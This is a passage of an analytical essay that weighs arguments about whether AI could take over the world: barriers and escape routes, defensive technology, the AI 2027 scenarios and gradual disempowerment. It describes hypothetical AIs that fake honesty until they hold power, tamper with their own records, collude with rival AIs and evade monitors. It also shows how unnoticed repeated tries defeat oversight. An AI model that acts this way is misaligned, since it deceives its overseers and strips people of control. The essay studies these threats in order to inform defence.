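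Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same kinds of control to contain AI. Financial rules and safety regulations already constrain most important decisions. Computer security adds the principle of least privilege, which gives each user only the access their task requires. An AI would also have to do well in minor roles before anyone gave it a major one, and an AI that stole or broke rules would lose its role early. In a later guide to AI as Normal Technology, they stress that many of these limits lie outside the AI, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. They say controlling AI without first giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

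That confidence is greatest where the AI is clumsy, because good behaviour in a minor role is poor evidence about an AI that behaves well only until it holds a major one. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem and regard it as a matter for engineers, who can examine an AI's internal workings and use other AIs to detect deception. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, because it involves classified abilities and needs deeper study. That is a reasonable limit for an essay, but the armed forces are where an AI could gain the most physical power from access that people had given it.

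Ball thinks a combination of obstacles would stop an AI from taking over the world, even if it were superintelligent and hostile and nobody had added any safeguards designed for AI. The AI would need capital. It would also have to deal with complex systems that it couldn't predict, discover facts that people had deliberately hidden, and get past many procedures that include human oversight. Ball doesn't claim that any one of these obstacles would be enough to stop it.

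### The arithmetic of barriers and routes

Simple numbers show why a combination of barriers can be so effective. Suppose an AI must escape from its developer, stay hidden, raise money, recruit helpers and obtain weapons. Suppose also that it has a 60% chance at each of these five barriers, and that they are independent, so that passing one makes it no more likely to pass the next:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.078, or about 8%

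The AI is more likely than not to pass any given barrier, and yet it fails about 12 times out of 13.

Similar arithmetic can also favour the attacker. If there are ten independent routes to takeover, each with its own five barriers, the AI needs only one of them to work:

1 − (1 − 0.6⁵)¹⁰ ≈ 0.555, or about 55%

People who agree about every barrier will therefore find takeover unlikely if they picture a single plan and likely if they picture many. But neither kind of independence is safe to assume, and the result changes a great deal without it. The 60% is invented, so only the differences between the table's rows are meaningful.

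| Assumption | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| One route, five independent barriers | 8% |
| Ten independent routes | 55% |
| Ten routes tried in turn, where each failure has a 50% chance of ending the whole attempt | 14% |
| One route, where a single skill opens all five barriers | 60% |
| One route, where the AI is equally likely to be strong (95% at each barrier) or weak (25%) | 39% |
| One route, with three unnoticed tries at each barrier | 72% |

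Barriers are not independent if the same skill gets an AI past several of them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists five things that AI would have to get much better at before it could cause a loss of control: planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. An AI that became very good at hiding its actions would surely become better at evading oversight too. The same dependence appears in the row with the strong and weak AIs, where the average chance of passing each barrier is still 60%, but nearly all of the danger comes from the strong AI, which would pass all five 77% of the time.

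The barriers also differ in difficulty. A commenter on *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to Ball, argues that what matters is whether the steps to catastrophe are implausibly difficult. The commenter thinks that causing a catastrophe with biology might be, but that escaping, persuading people and scheming clearly are not. If an AI had only a 5% chance of passing one barrier, its overall chance on that route could not exceed 5%, however easily it passed the others. Having ten routes would not help much either if they all led to that same barrier. The sceptics' case would therefore be stronger if they could identify one barrier that is on every route and that no AI is likely to pass. The best candidate is probably the need for human labour to keep the machines running.

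Routes are not independent if a failure on one alerts the defenders of the others. A bank that catches one forged payment will look for more. An AI could avoid this by trying every route at once, as MIRI suggests, but it would then have more preparations to conceal.

The last row may be the most important, because the 8% depends on the AI having only one try at each barrier. If it can fail twice without anyone noticing, its chance at each barrier rises from 60% to about 94%, and five barriers offer little protection. Making sure people notice a failure and act on it would do more good than adding more barriers.

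### Defences designed for human attackers

The main reply to the sceptics is that people designed these institutions to stop other people. Human attackers are few, slow and mortal, and fear of punishment deters most would-be attackers. A bank can survive with imperfect controls because most of its clerks would never rob it, and the dishonest ones must first find each other. An AI could run as thousands of copies that shared a goal. It could wait for decades without ageing or giving up, and the threat of prison would not deter it.

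Speed may matter most. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the physicist Anthony Aguirre asks the host to imagine trying to control a version of Aguirre that runs a thousand times faster. He thinks neither the host nor the United States government could do it. At that speed, a 60-hour weekend when nobody checked the records would give him almost seven years to work.

Lee answers that most important projects can't go faster than the physical world allows. In his essay on controlling AI agents, he imagines an AI that draws a perfect blueprint for a factory in five minutes. The factory would still take months or years to build, so its owners would lose very little by spending a week or a month checking the plan. Narayanan and Kapoor add that few tasks really need superhuman speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part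 and leave people in charge of the whole.

Some barriers also work the same way whoever the attacker is. If an account has no permission to move money, thinking quickly or having no fear of prison doesn't give its user that permission. Punishment can still matter to an AI, since one that cares about reaching some goal has a reason to avoid being deleted or retrained. Defenders can also do things to an AI that they couldn't do to a human conspirator, such as recording everything it writes, testing copies of it in invented situations and looking inside it for signs of deception.

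These answers are good where the barrier is a building site or a missing permission, but less convincing where it is somebody's judgement. A commenter on Lee's essay at Understanding AI argued that human approval protects nobody if the AI can get its plans approved, perhaps just by producing excellent ones for a long time. The commenter also pointed out that confining an AI to one part of a computer works only if it can't break out. Lee had written that he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, so part of this dispute is about how capable AI will become rather than how strong the defences are.

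One of Lee's arguments does apply to very capable AI. He says people would not face it alone, just as anyone can play a chess program on equal terms by running another copy and making the moves it recommends. The best AI would face humans advised by the second-best, which he says would probably be only a few months behind. This answers the point about speed, because the defenders' AI would also be fast. But the second-best AI might go rogue too, as Carlsmith warned, and it could respond in time only if people had given it enough access.

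### Conspirators, conquerors and other precedents

Nobody has ever taken over the world, but this is weaker evidence that takeover is hard than it sounds. Suppose historians could agree on twenty serious attempts, all of which failed. If each had had a 14% chance of success, all twenty would still have failed about 5% of the time. The record therefore makes a very high chance of success implausible, but it is little evidence about whether the true chance is one in ten or one in a million. Those attempts also came from people who needed food and sleep and whose followers could desert them.

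Plots to take over a single country have succeeded more often. Army officers have overthrown many governments, usually because they already commanded the soldiers nearest the capital. Institutions have been much better at stopping outsiders than at stopping people who already held the weapons. This supports Lee's advice to keep AI away from weapons and other critical systems, but it gives little reassurance if people ignore that advice.

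Those who expect takeover can also point to precedents. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, part of a history textbook, describes how several hundred Spaniards defeated empires with millions of inhabitants. The Inca ruler Atahualpa had about forty thousand soldiers nearby when Francisco Pizarro's men ambushed and captured him. Historians attribute these victories to the Spaniards' boldness, their guns and horses, and divisions within both empires that brought them local allies. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* concludes from such cases that a small group with superior minds could take over a society without controlling most of its resources, by seizing a few "critical levers of power" and using the society's own organisation to control the rest. It also cites Portugal, a small and fairly poor kingdom that used slightly better ships and cannon to control sea routes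 from Africa to Southeast Asia.

A commenter at Understanding AI objects that the Europeans were no cleverer than the people they conquered. Apart from the diseases they carried, their great advantage was the modern weapons they brought with them, and making guns from scratch would have taken them decades. The conquests are therefore good evidence that a badly outnumbered attacker can win, which counts against Lee's claim that a lack of resources would be decisive, but they do little to show that intelligence alone is enough. An AI would have to obtain its weapons from the society it was attacking, although many modern weapons are connected to computers. It could also look for allies among rival governments, as the Spaniards did among the enemies of the Aztecs.

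In a 2016 talk, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski pointed out that Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into its carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns lost a campaign against emus in the 1930s because the birds scattered. These examples show that intelligence can fail against an opponent that won't cooperate. But the Australians had little at stake and gave up, and people have wiped out many other species without trying to.

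AI may not belong with any of these cases. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI risk has no useful reference class, no set of similar past events from which to calculate a probability. They use this to criticise people who estimate the probability of doom, but it also prevents anyone from calculating that the probability is close to zero. They rely instead on a comparison with electricity, computers and the internet, which took decades to change the economy and left people time to adapt. *AI is not normal technology* replies that a gradual start would not show that AI will keep behaving like those inventions.

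The two sides have since agreed on part of this. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) wrote a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. They agree that AI will mostly behave like a normal technology until "strong" artificial general intelligence appears, if it ever does. Existing institutions have a good chance of containing AI before then, but the two groups still disagree about whether those institutions could contain what might come after.

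## The case that defences can improve as fast as AI

Lee and Ball mostly rely on obstacles that already exist. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, focuses more on the defences people could have by the time a dangerous AI arrives. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) assumes for the sake of argument that AI becomes superintelligent within a few years and turns against humanity, but he still doubts that it would win easily.

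He is replying to the darker of the two endings of AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors about an American company called OpenBrain. Its researchers find signs that their best AI, Agent-4, is working against them. But a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it rather than to people. Agent-5 wins the trust of the US government and secretly makes a deal with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. Both countries build vast numbers of robots and weapons on their AIs' advice, then agree to replace the two AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which supposedly serves everyone. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everybody with biological weapons that have spread unnoticed, and drones kill the survivors.

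Buterin's main objection is that the scenario makes the leading AI far more powerful while leaving everyone else's defences roughly where they are. It includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, yet a year later people are as vulnerable to a new virus as they are today. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings. He expects AI to develop more slowly than the scenario suggests, and thinks more time would strengthen his case.

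### Stopping an engineered disease

Buterin lists three kinds of defence that people are already developing against airborne disease. Filters, better ventilation and ultraviolet lamps make indoor air safer. With automatic tests, people could learn within hours that they are infected, while sensors monitor the environment for unfamiliar viruses. Other methods would strengthen the immune system, especially in the airways.

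To estimate their combined effect, he uses the basic reproduction number, the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. For measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, the usual estimate is 12 to 18. Buterin supposes that cleaner air cuts transmission fourfold, that infected people who learn of it immediately and stay at home cut it threefold, and that a modest boost to immunity cuts it by a factor of 1.5:

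4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Dividing the top estimate for measles by 18 gives 1, at which the outbreak stops growing. Dividing the bottom estimate by 18 gives about 0.67, so the outbreak would die out. These factors are guesses, and Buterin puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20, but he thinks much larger reductions are possible.

A release in many cities at once would still be a catastrophe, but a much smaller one than in AI 2027, where the viruses reach almost everyone on Earth. At a reproduction number of 0.67, each round of infections is two-thirds the size of the last, so a million people infected directly would lead to about three million cases in total.

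The calculation only works if the defences are nearly everywhere. If half of all transmission took place in buildings without them, the top figure for measles would fall only from 18 to 9.5, and almost everyone would still catch it. The tests also have to detect new viruses. PCR, the standard laboratory test for Covid-19, can find only genetic sequences that its designers already know, so Buterin is counting on more complex methods. Without the threefold gain from testing, the other defences would reduce the figure only to 3, and the disease would spread fast.

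An attacker could also design a disease to get around these measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity, and warns that AI may increase that advantage. Buterin admits that his argument doesn't cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules) or the mosquito-sized killer drones that also appear in AI 2027. He thinks neither could bring a sudden, complete victory, and it is easier to see how people would defend against them.

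He wants a high chance that any attack would at least partly fail, which might be enough to deter an AI that was already doing well. He does not claim that humanity would come through a biological war in good shape.

### Finding the bugs first

Sensors and filters are of little use if the attacker can switch them off. Buterin believes that the long-run balance in computer security strongly favours defenders, although he says the public and many professionals think true security is a lost cause and the best anyone can do is fix bugs quickly.

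Suppose an AI can find every bug in a program. If only attackers have it, they can break into almost anything, but if developers have it too, they can fix the bugs before releasing the program, and attackers using the same tool will find nothing. The same goes for AI that can carry out formal verification, a computer-checked proof that a program meets a precise specification.

Buterin expects some programs to still go wrong because people have not worked out exactly what they want, which better code can't fix. He also expects companies to tolerate bugs in unimportant software, because they would rather spend the savings on new features. He thinks neither exception applies to whether an attacker can take over "the thing keeping us alive". Critical hardware would need similar treatment, and manufacturers would have to design their production lines so that others could check the result.

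His evidence of a trend is thin. It is a chart of falling bug rates in the most carefully written software, which he took from a survey by an AI research tool, and he acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most experts. He also has an argument that doesn't depend on the chart. He points to the 100 million superintelligent copies in AI 2027, which think 2,400 times as fast as a person. If they couldn't write software without dangerous flaws, he says, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario assumes. This is a good argument that secure software is possible, but a weaker one that people would get it, because the copies would have to be willing to write it for them.

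Defences also improve only if somebody pays for the work. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag behind in security, argues that studies of how higher spending by both sides shifts the balance between them assume defenders will actually spend the money. Attackers will use the new bug finders on a hospital even if the hospital never runs one itself.

### Advisers loyal to their users

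An AI might not have to defeat any defences if it could persuade people not to build them. It could convince them that there was no danger, or that anyone preparing for an attack was a criminal. Buterin proposes countering this by giving people their own AI advisers, which would run on their devices and act in their interests. A person would then have help nearly as intelligent as the opponent, like Lee's chess player with a second copy of the program.

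An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app that scans messages for things like rumours and suspicious links. Buterin thinks that demand for protection from scams could pay for better versions. He also wants people to get information from many separate sources, so that no single AI could shape all of it. He accepts that reaching everyone within a few years would be very difficult. But it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and company staff who make the key decisions, many of whom, he says, already consult several AIs.

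Advisers like these would be most useful against lies and tricks, but Agent-5 in AI 2027 needs few of either. Most of its advice is excellent, and officials want to believe it is safe because they are afraid of losing to China. Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that their story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. A loyal adviser could warn officials that the evidence for Agent-5's safety was weak, but human researchers had already given them that warning about Agent-4 and lost the vote.

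Buterin says that his defences depend on three conditions. First, local authorities, human or AI, must run the world's physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. Second, that AI must be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once. Third, it must not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to do the work of defence. He thinks the first condition could go either way, because governments might all buy their systems from one company or choose a mixture of local and open-source ones. He bases his view that the other two are achievable on his arguments about bugs and advisers.

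### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts much of this argument. He thinks a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular takeover plan, including a biological attack, if it prepared carefully. He also suspects that a real takeover would look more like a messy war than the clean strike in his story.

He objects that by 2028 nobody would be able to build the defences. In his story, humanity never learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so Buterin's loyal advisers can't exist. The leading companies also absorb their competitors or drive them out of business, and almost all new technology then comes from AIs with misaligned goals. Those AIs could cure cancer while leaving people defenceless against a new virus, which answers the charge of inconsistency.

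The researcher Abram Demski, commenting on the same post, says that if any one defence stood in the way of a takeover, the AIs could simply not invent it or could produce a poor version. Like MIRI, he also says that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than the plan in AI 2027, so refuting that plan would not make humanity much safer.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, questions whether the AIs could hold back ideas for defences without being detected. OpenBrain's employees don't want to die, so Davidson imagines them asking their AI for the 50 most promising defences while human experts write their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that the AI was misaligned, and the company could train it to stop holding back. He thinks a company is unlikely to go to so much trouble.

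Kokotajlo replied by comparing the AI to OpenAI. Experts could easily list good ways to limit OpenAI's power that the company is not pursuing, he said, but few people take this as proof of bad intentions. An AI could likewise fund many impressive defence projects and neglect the few that would stop it. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought the comparison would fail if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI and pressed it for results. Kokotajlo agreed, but said he was imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI and whose few worried employees had little influence.

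Yudkowsky, who had not read Buterin's essay, objected more generally to the hope that defensive AI will stay ahead. Some people have developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots. Yudkowsky asked where the AI was that could talk them out of these delusions, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone to invest heavily in defences. These examples show that people can neglect defences that are within their reach. People might try harder if their survival obviously depended on it, but in AI 2027 that dependence never becomes obvious.

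Buterin himself writes that defence is unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead of everyone else. The disagreement is therefore about whether there will be several AIs of comparable ability, with at least one of them loyal to people. In AI 2027, DeepCent is never more than about three months behind OpenBrain during the crucial year, but its AI is no more loyal to people than OpenBrain's.

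### How much a six-month lead is worth

Kokotajlo fears that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI would think of something they had missed or would sabotage their work. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But he expects making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months.

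The value of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same, but if the growth rate itself keeps rising, the ratio grows. In the worst case, the first AI to make a sudden leap then finds all the other improvements before anyone else. The table shows the leader's advantage when ability, however it is measured, doubles at a steady rate.

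| Time for ability to double | Rival one month behind | Rival three months behind | Rival six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |

In AI 2027, the copies of Agent-4 make a year's progress in AI algorithms every week. At that pace, a company six months behind would be missing about 26 years of progress.

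Physical things take longer to change. Davidson thinks a six-month delay would be acceptable, because installing defences widely would take years, and so would an AI takeover. The dates in the scenario partly support him. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027, and the killing begins in mid-2030. A loyal AI that reached Agent-5's level six months later would still have about two years to fit filters and sensors. He concludes that people should be much happier about a world where just one company makes its AI trustworthy, and that this is a reason not to merge all the companies into a single project.

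This reply is stronger against a virus than against an army. Kokotajlo points out that even if France had a power grid and a network that no AI could hack, it would still have to defeat a huge force of robots and drones built by American and Chinese factories. The robot economy in AI 2027 doubles in about a year or a little less, so a rival that started six months later with equal resources would be smaller by a factor of about 1.4 and might be able to hold out. France has no such economy in the story, so it would have to defend itself against a far larger opponent.

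Finnveden suggested that the armed forces could use AIs from several companies, so that no single AI commanded everything. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could do this, but expected it to refuse. He thought that using several companies' AIs would slow the race against China, that the government would already believe its AI was safe, and that the AI would lobby against the idea.

### Whether a rival AI would side with people

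Simple arithmetic illustrates Carlsmith's warning that rival AIs might go rogue too. Suppose five companies each have a 20% chance of building a loyal AI. If their chances are independent, at least one of them will succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, or about 67%

If they all use the same method, and it works either for everyone or for no one, the probability is still 20%. Demski expects reality to be closer to this case, because even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

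Finnveden thinks that if there were several superintelligences and all were misaligned, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why an AI would not make a deal with people instead. An AI that did could inform on all the others. People can also offer contracts backed by courts, whereas an AI that plans to seize power by lying and breaking the law gives its partners good reason to doubt its promises. He compared this to revolutions, after which the victors often turn on each other. People might not have to give up much in a deal, if the AI had little use for resources beyond a certain amount.

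Finnveden favours offering such deals but doubts that they would reliably prevent a takeover. An AI with a large appetite for resources might want a big share of everything humanity could ever own, and he thinks people would probably not make a credible offer of that much, even if it would save them. The AIs could also arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power after a takeover, so that they would not have to rely on promises. And people might be unable to tell which accusations were true once the AIs were far more intelligent than them. A commenter, Thane Ruthenis, went further, arguing that people could never enforce a deal with a superintelligence, and that it would rig any tool it gave them for checking its honesty.

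Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to strike useful deals, and that people might well not be. But he thought some evidence might be easy for people to understand, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy itself out of a laboratory. His argument also makes Buterin's position less demanding, because an informer doesn't have to share human values as long as it expects to do better by helping people than by joining the other AIs.

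### The limits on a loyal defender

A loyal AI would also have to follow rules that its opponent could ignore. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that this leaves law-abiding defenders more constrained than attackers. Barten and Martin (2025) make the same point in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*. They argue that a hostile AI could copy itself onto any server it broke into and pay helpers with stolen money, whereas a defensive AI would have to stay within the law because its owners would be liable for what it did. In return, the defensive AI would have lawful money and staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities.

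A defensive AI's powers would depend on who ran it. A private security company could protect its clients' computers but might have few legal powers beyond that. A police force could act only within its own territory and only after an AI had broken a law, so it could not stop an AI that took over without committing a crime. Agent-5 in AI 2027 comes close to this, since it mostly obeys the rules and does something nefarious only when it is extremely sure that nobody will catch it. An army or a secret service could go further, at the risk of starting a war. Governments could give defensive AIs wider powers, but Barten and Martin warn that these might themselves be dangerous.

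Buterin's preferred defences avoid much of this problem. He wants to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it for attack. An air filter or a program without bugs doesn't need legal authority to act against anyone. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where possible, but notes that society deals with murder by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armour. He thinks safety from superintelligence similarly depends on the most powerful AIs being trustworthy.

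### A scenario with close rivals

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin and Davidson to write scenarios in which people keep control. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since published one that meets both disputed conditions, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In this scenario, OpenBrain has two American competitors that begin 2027 only one month behind. This is closer to the real situation at the start of 2026, when several companies were competing for the lead. One competitor builds a loyal AI called Elara-3.

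People have trouble telling which AI to trust. The US government orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other. Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts doubt on its accuser, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway, but by then it has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and formed an alliance with China's AI. It later releases itself on the internet, and more than a dozen governments start using it.

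The two rogue AIs gain control of many weapons but estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over. They could wait to build up strength, but Elara-3 has far more computing power and would soon overtake them. They therefore offer Elara-3 a deal. It could do as it likes with Earth and would manage a quarter of the rest of the universe on behalf of the United States and its allies. The rogue AIs would take the other three-quarters.

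The scenario's main author believes a loyal AI has two natural advantages: it is telling the truth, and people will help it if they realise this. But a misaligned AI can act without permission and exploit any field where attack is easier than defence. He is more optimistic than his colleagues about making AI loyal, and Kokotajlo finds the final treaty a little too quick and too hopeful. The main author still thinks the rogue AIs would have taken over if they had had more time before Elara-3 overtook them.

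## The case that power will be handed over without a break-in

Some writers expect people to give real AI systems access, authority and equipment because they will profit from doing so. In AI 2027, Agent-5 gets most of its power from officials who ask for its advice and then follow it. In the early stages of Karnofsky's scenario, companies hand over power by putting AIs to work throughout the economy.

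Computer security exists mainly to keep unauthorised people and programs out. A hospital can install every patch and take its equipment off the internet, but this won't stop an AI that it has put in charge of ordering drugs and scheduling operations from misusing that role. The AI has a valid account and legitimate reasons to use it. An AI that misuses its position is like a dishonest employee, so the controls that Lee recommends for dishonest staff still apply, but only if whoever does the checking is independent and has time to do it.

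### AIs that behave well until they hold enough positions

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) doubts that a catastrophe would begin with one powerful AI taking its creators by surprise. He describes training as a search through a vast number of possible systems, in which developers keep those that score well. Some of these systems might seek influence for its own sake, and they would score well too, since doing a job well is a good way to be given more responsibility. If developers then favour systems that seem honest, the best strategy for a system seeking influence is to seem honest.

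Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. One reason for hope is that training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it becomes sophisticated enough to fake it.

At first, influence-seeking AIs would gain power much as Karnofsky's do, by being useful and earning money for their owners. Occasionally one would go badly wrong, as when an automated company disappears with its customers' money. People would deal with these failures, but if they dealt with the small ones well, they might never see one large enough to frighten them into changing course. They would also come to rely on AI to find the bad systems, and those AIs could be seeking influence too.

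Eventually the world would depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. An influence-seeking AI would then have more to gain from a collapse than from continuing to behave well. Christiano expects this collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would stop behaving as intended, the disruption would lead others to do the same, and frightened people would make things worse. The AIs would not need to agree on anything beforehand, because they would all be responding to the same opportunity.

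He also describes a quieter ending, in which police forces, government offices and armies become more and more automated until one day military leaders give an order and nothing happens. They try to respond, but they depend on the same machines to do so. A commenter on the essay worried that readers would think this meant no robot armies were involved. If the only effective armies are robotic, the takeover may be bloodless simply because nobody can fight it.

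In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives a reason why people might not see this coming. At present, people often have to understand a job quite well before they can hand it to an AI. But AI could also work out how to use AI in new fields, so organisations may end up relying on systems that none of their staff ever understood.

The scenario depends on many AIs waiting for the right moment. Christiano expects some to misjudge it and be caught, and each of these would give people evidence about the rest. His argument is therefore strongest if people repair each failure as a separate fault without asking how many other systems came from the same training.

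### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose their influence without any AI plotting against them. People steer the economy and the state deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and his colleagues think it matters more that economies, states and cultures have never been able to run without people.

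In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Businesses need people both to make things and to buy them. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what those people wanted.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and used machines for policing could ignore its citizens even more easily. Culture has also depended on people. Ideas that ruin the communities that hold them tend to disappear with them, but a harmful idea could outlast its human believers if AIs were spreading it among themselves.

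Many people would presumably notice and object. Kulveit and his colleagues reply that companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to those that don't, and that countries face the same pressure from rivals. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they now get their money from a state that no longer depends on their taxes.

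In the milder outcome, people stay rich but no longer decide much. In the worse one, they can't afford land or energy because AI businesses outbid them. Making each AI follow its instructions would not be enough to prevent either outcome, and Kulveit and his colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing them.

The comparison with oil states supports only part of this argument. Citizens of those states have less influence, but other people have more. If AI did all the work, power might likewise pass to whoever owned the AI. That would be a disaster for everyone else, but humans would still be in control. Kulveit and his colleagues think the owners would lose control too, because AI would do too much, too fast, for anyone to oversee.

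*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI advances without interruption while people lose influence. But mass unemployment could cause a financial crash, or bring in a government that halts the building of data centres. The usual reply is that a country that stops will fall behind, but this is less convincing if the largest economies stop together.

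Christiano's scenario is a takeover as defined here. People choose to give the AIs jobs, but they don't intend to give them the power to ignore orders, and they can't get that power back. Gradual disempowerment mostly falls outside the definition, because people would have agreed to each transfer and the AIs might do what they were told throughout, even though nobody would have chosen the final result. It would become a takeover if people tried to reclaim some function and the AIs running it refused to give it up. The difference may not matter much to anyone who cares about humanity's future.

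### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

AI companies have handed over more of their work to AI than almost anyone else. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to a stock market filing described in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a "contribution" or state how much of the code is used without human changes. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*.

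Reviewing it all is a big job. Anthropic's average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who did nothing but check code for eight hours would have less than 11 minutes for each amount that used to be a full day's output:

480 minutes ÷ 45 ≈ 10.7 minutes

The volume of code is a poor measure of how much needs checking, but few people could read that much carefully. According to the filing, Claude increasingly reviews code as well as writing it.

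OpenAI has published figures on research as well as code, which the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By October 2026, the company's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. Without help, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set the research priorities and decide whether to release or pause a system, so the company has delegated much more labour than authority. But it is hard to delegate the labour without the authority if the people in charge have to rely on AI to know what the work contains.

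Armed forces have already begun to delegate decisions about whom to kill to AI. The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and recommends targets and weapons. It used Claude to rank the targets and draft legal justifications for each strike, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). With Maven's help, the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One was an elementary school in Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

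People dispute how much AI was to blame, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The main accounts agree that American records wrongly listed the school as a military site. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that an analyst noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a tool not linked to the targeting database. The former military officials and other sources quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) therefore blame people. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have exposed it.

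Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry attribute a larger role to AI. They told the Los Angeles Times (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026) that some staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date information. Palantir replies that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The head of US Central Command, which carried out the attack, has said humans make the final decisions. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes the available reporting doesn't show an AI deciding by itself to attack a school.

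Minab shows how people can keep the final decision while losing much of their ability to make it well, even though no AI went rogue. Maven cut the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The Defense Secretary's cuts had reduced Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. The cuts were a human choice, and with more reviewers the same software might have been safer. But the Pentagon then moved to delegate more. After the inquiry's first details came out, it announced an initiative for AI agents, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Palantir has also added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and has already caught some anomalies.

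### Whether delegation would stay under control

Lee, Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people can limit an AI's access and withdraw it if something goes wrong. For this to work, someone has to track what all the AIs can do together, since a hundred modest permissions might add up to control of a company. The organisation also has to be able to manage without the AI. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. iXBT reported that the median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. Switching to another company's AI would be much easier, and would help if only one model were faulty, but it would leave people just as dependent on AI in general.

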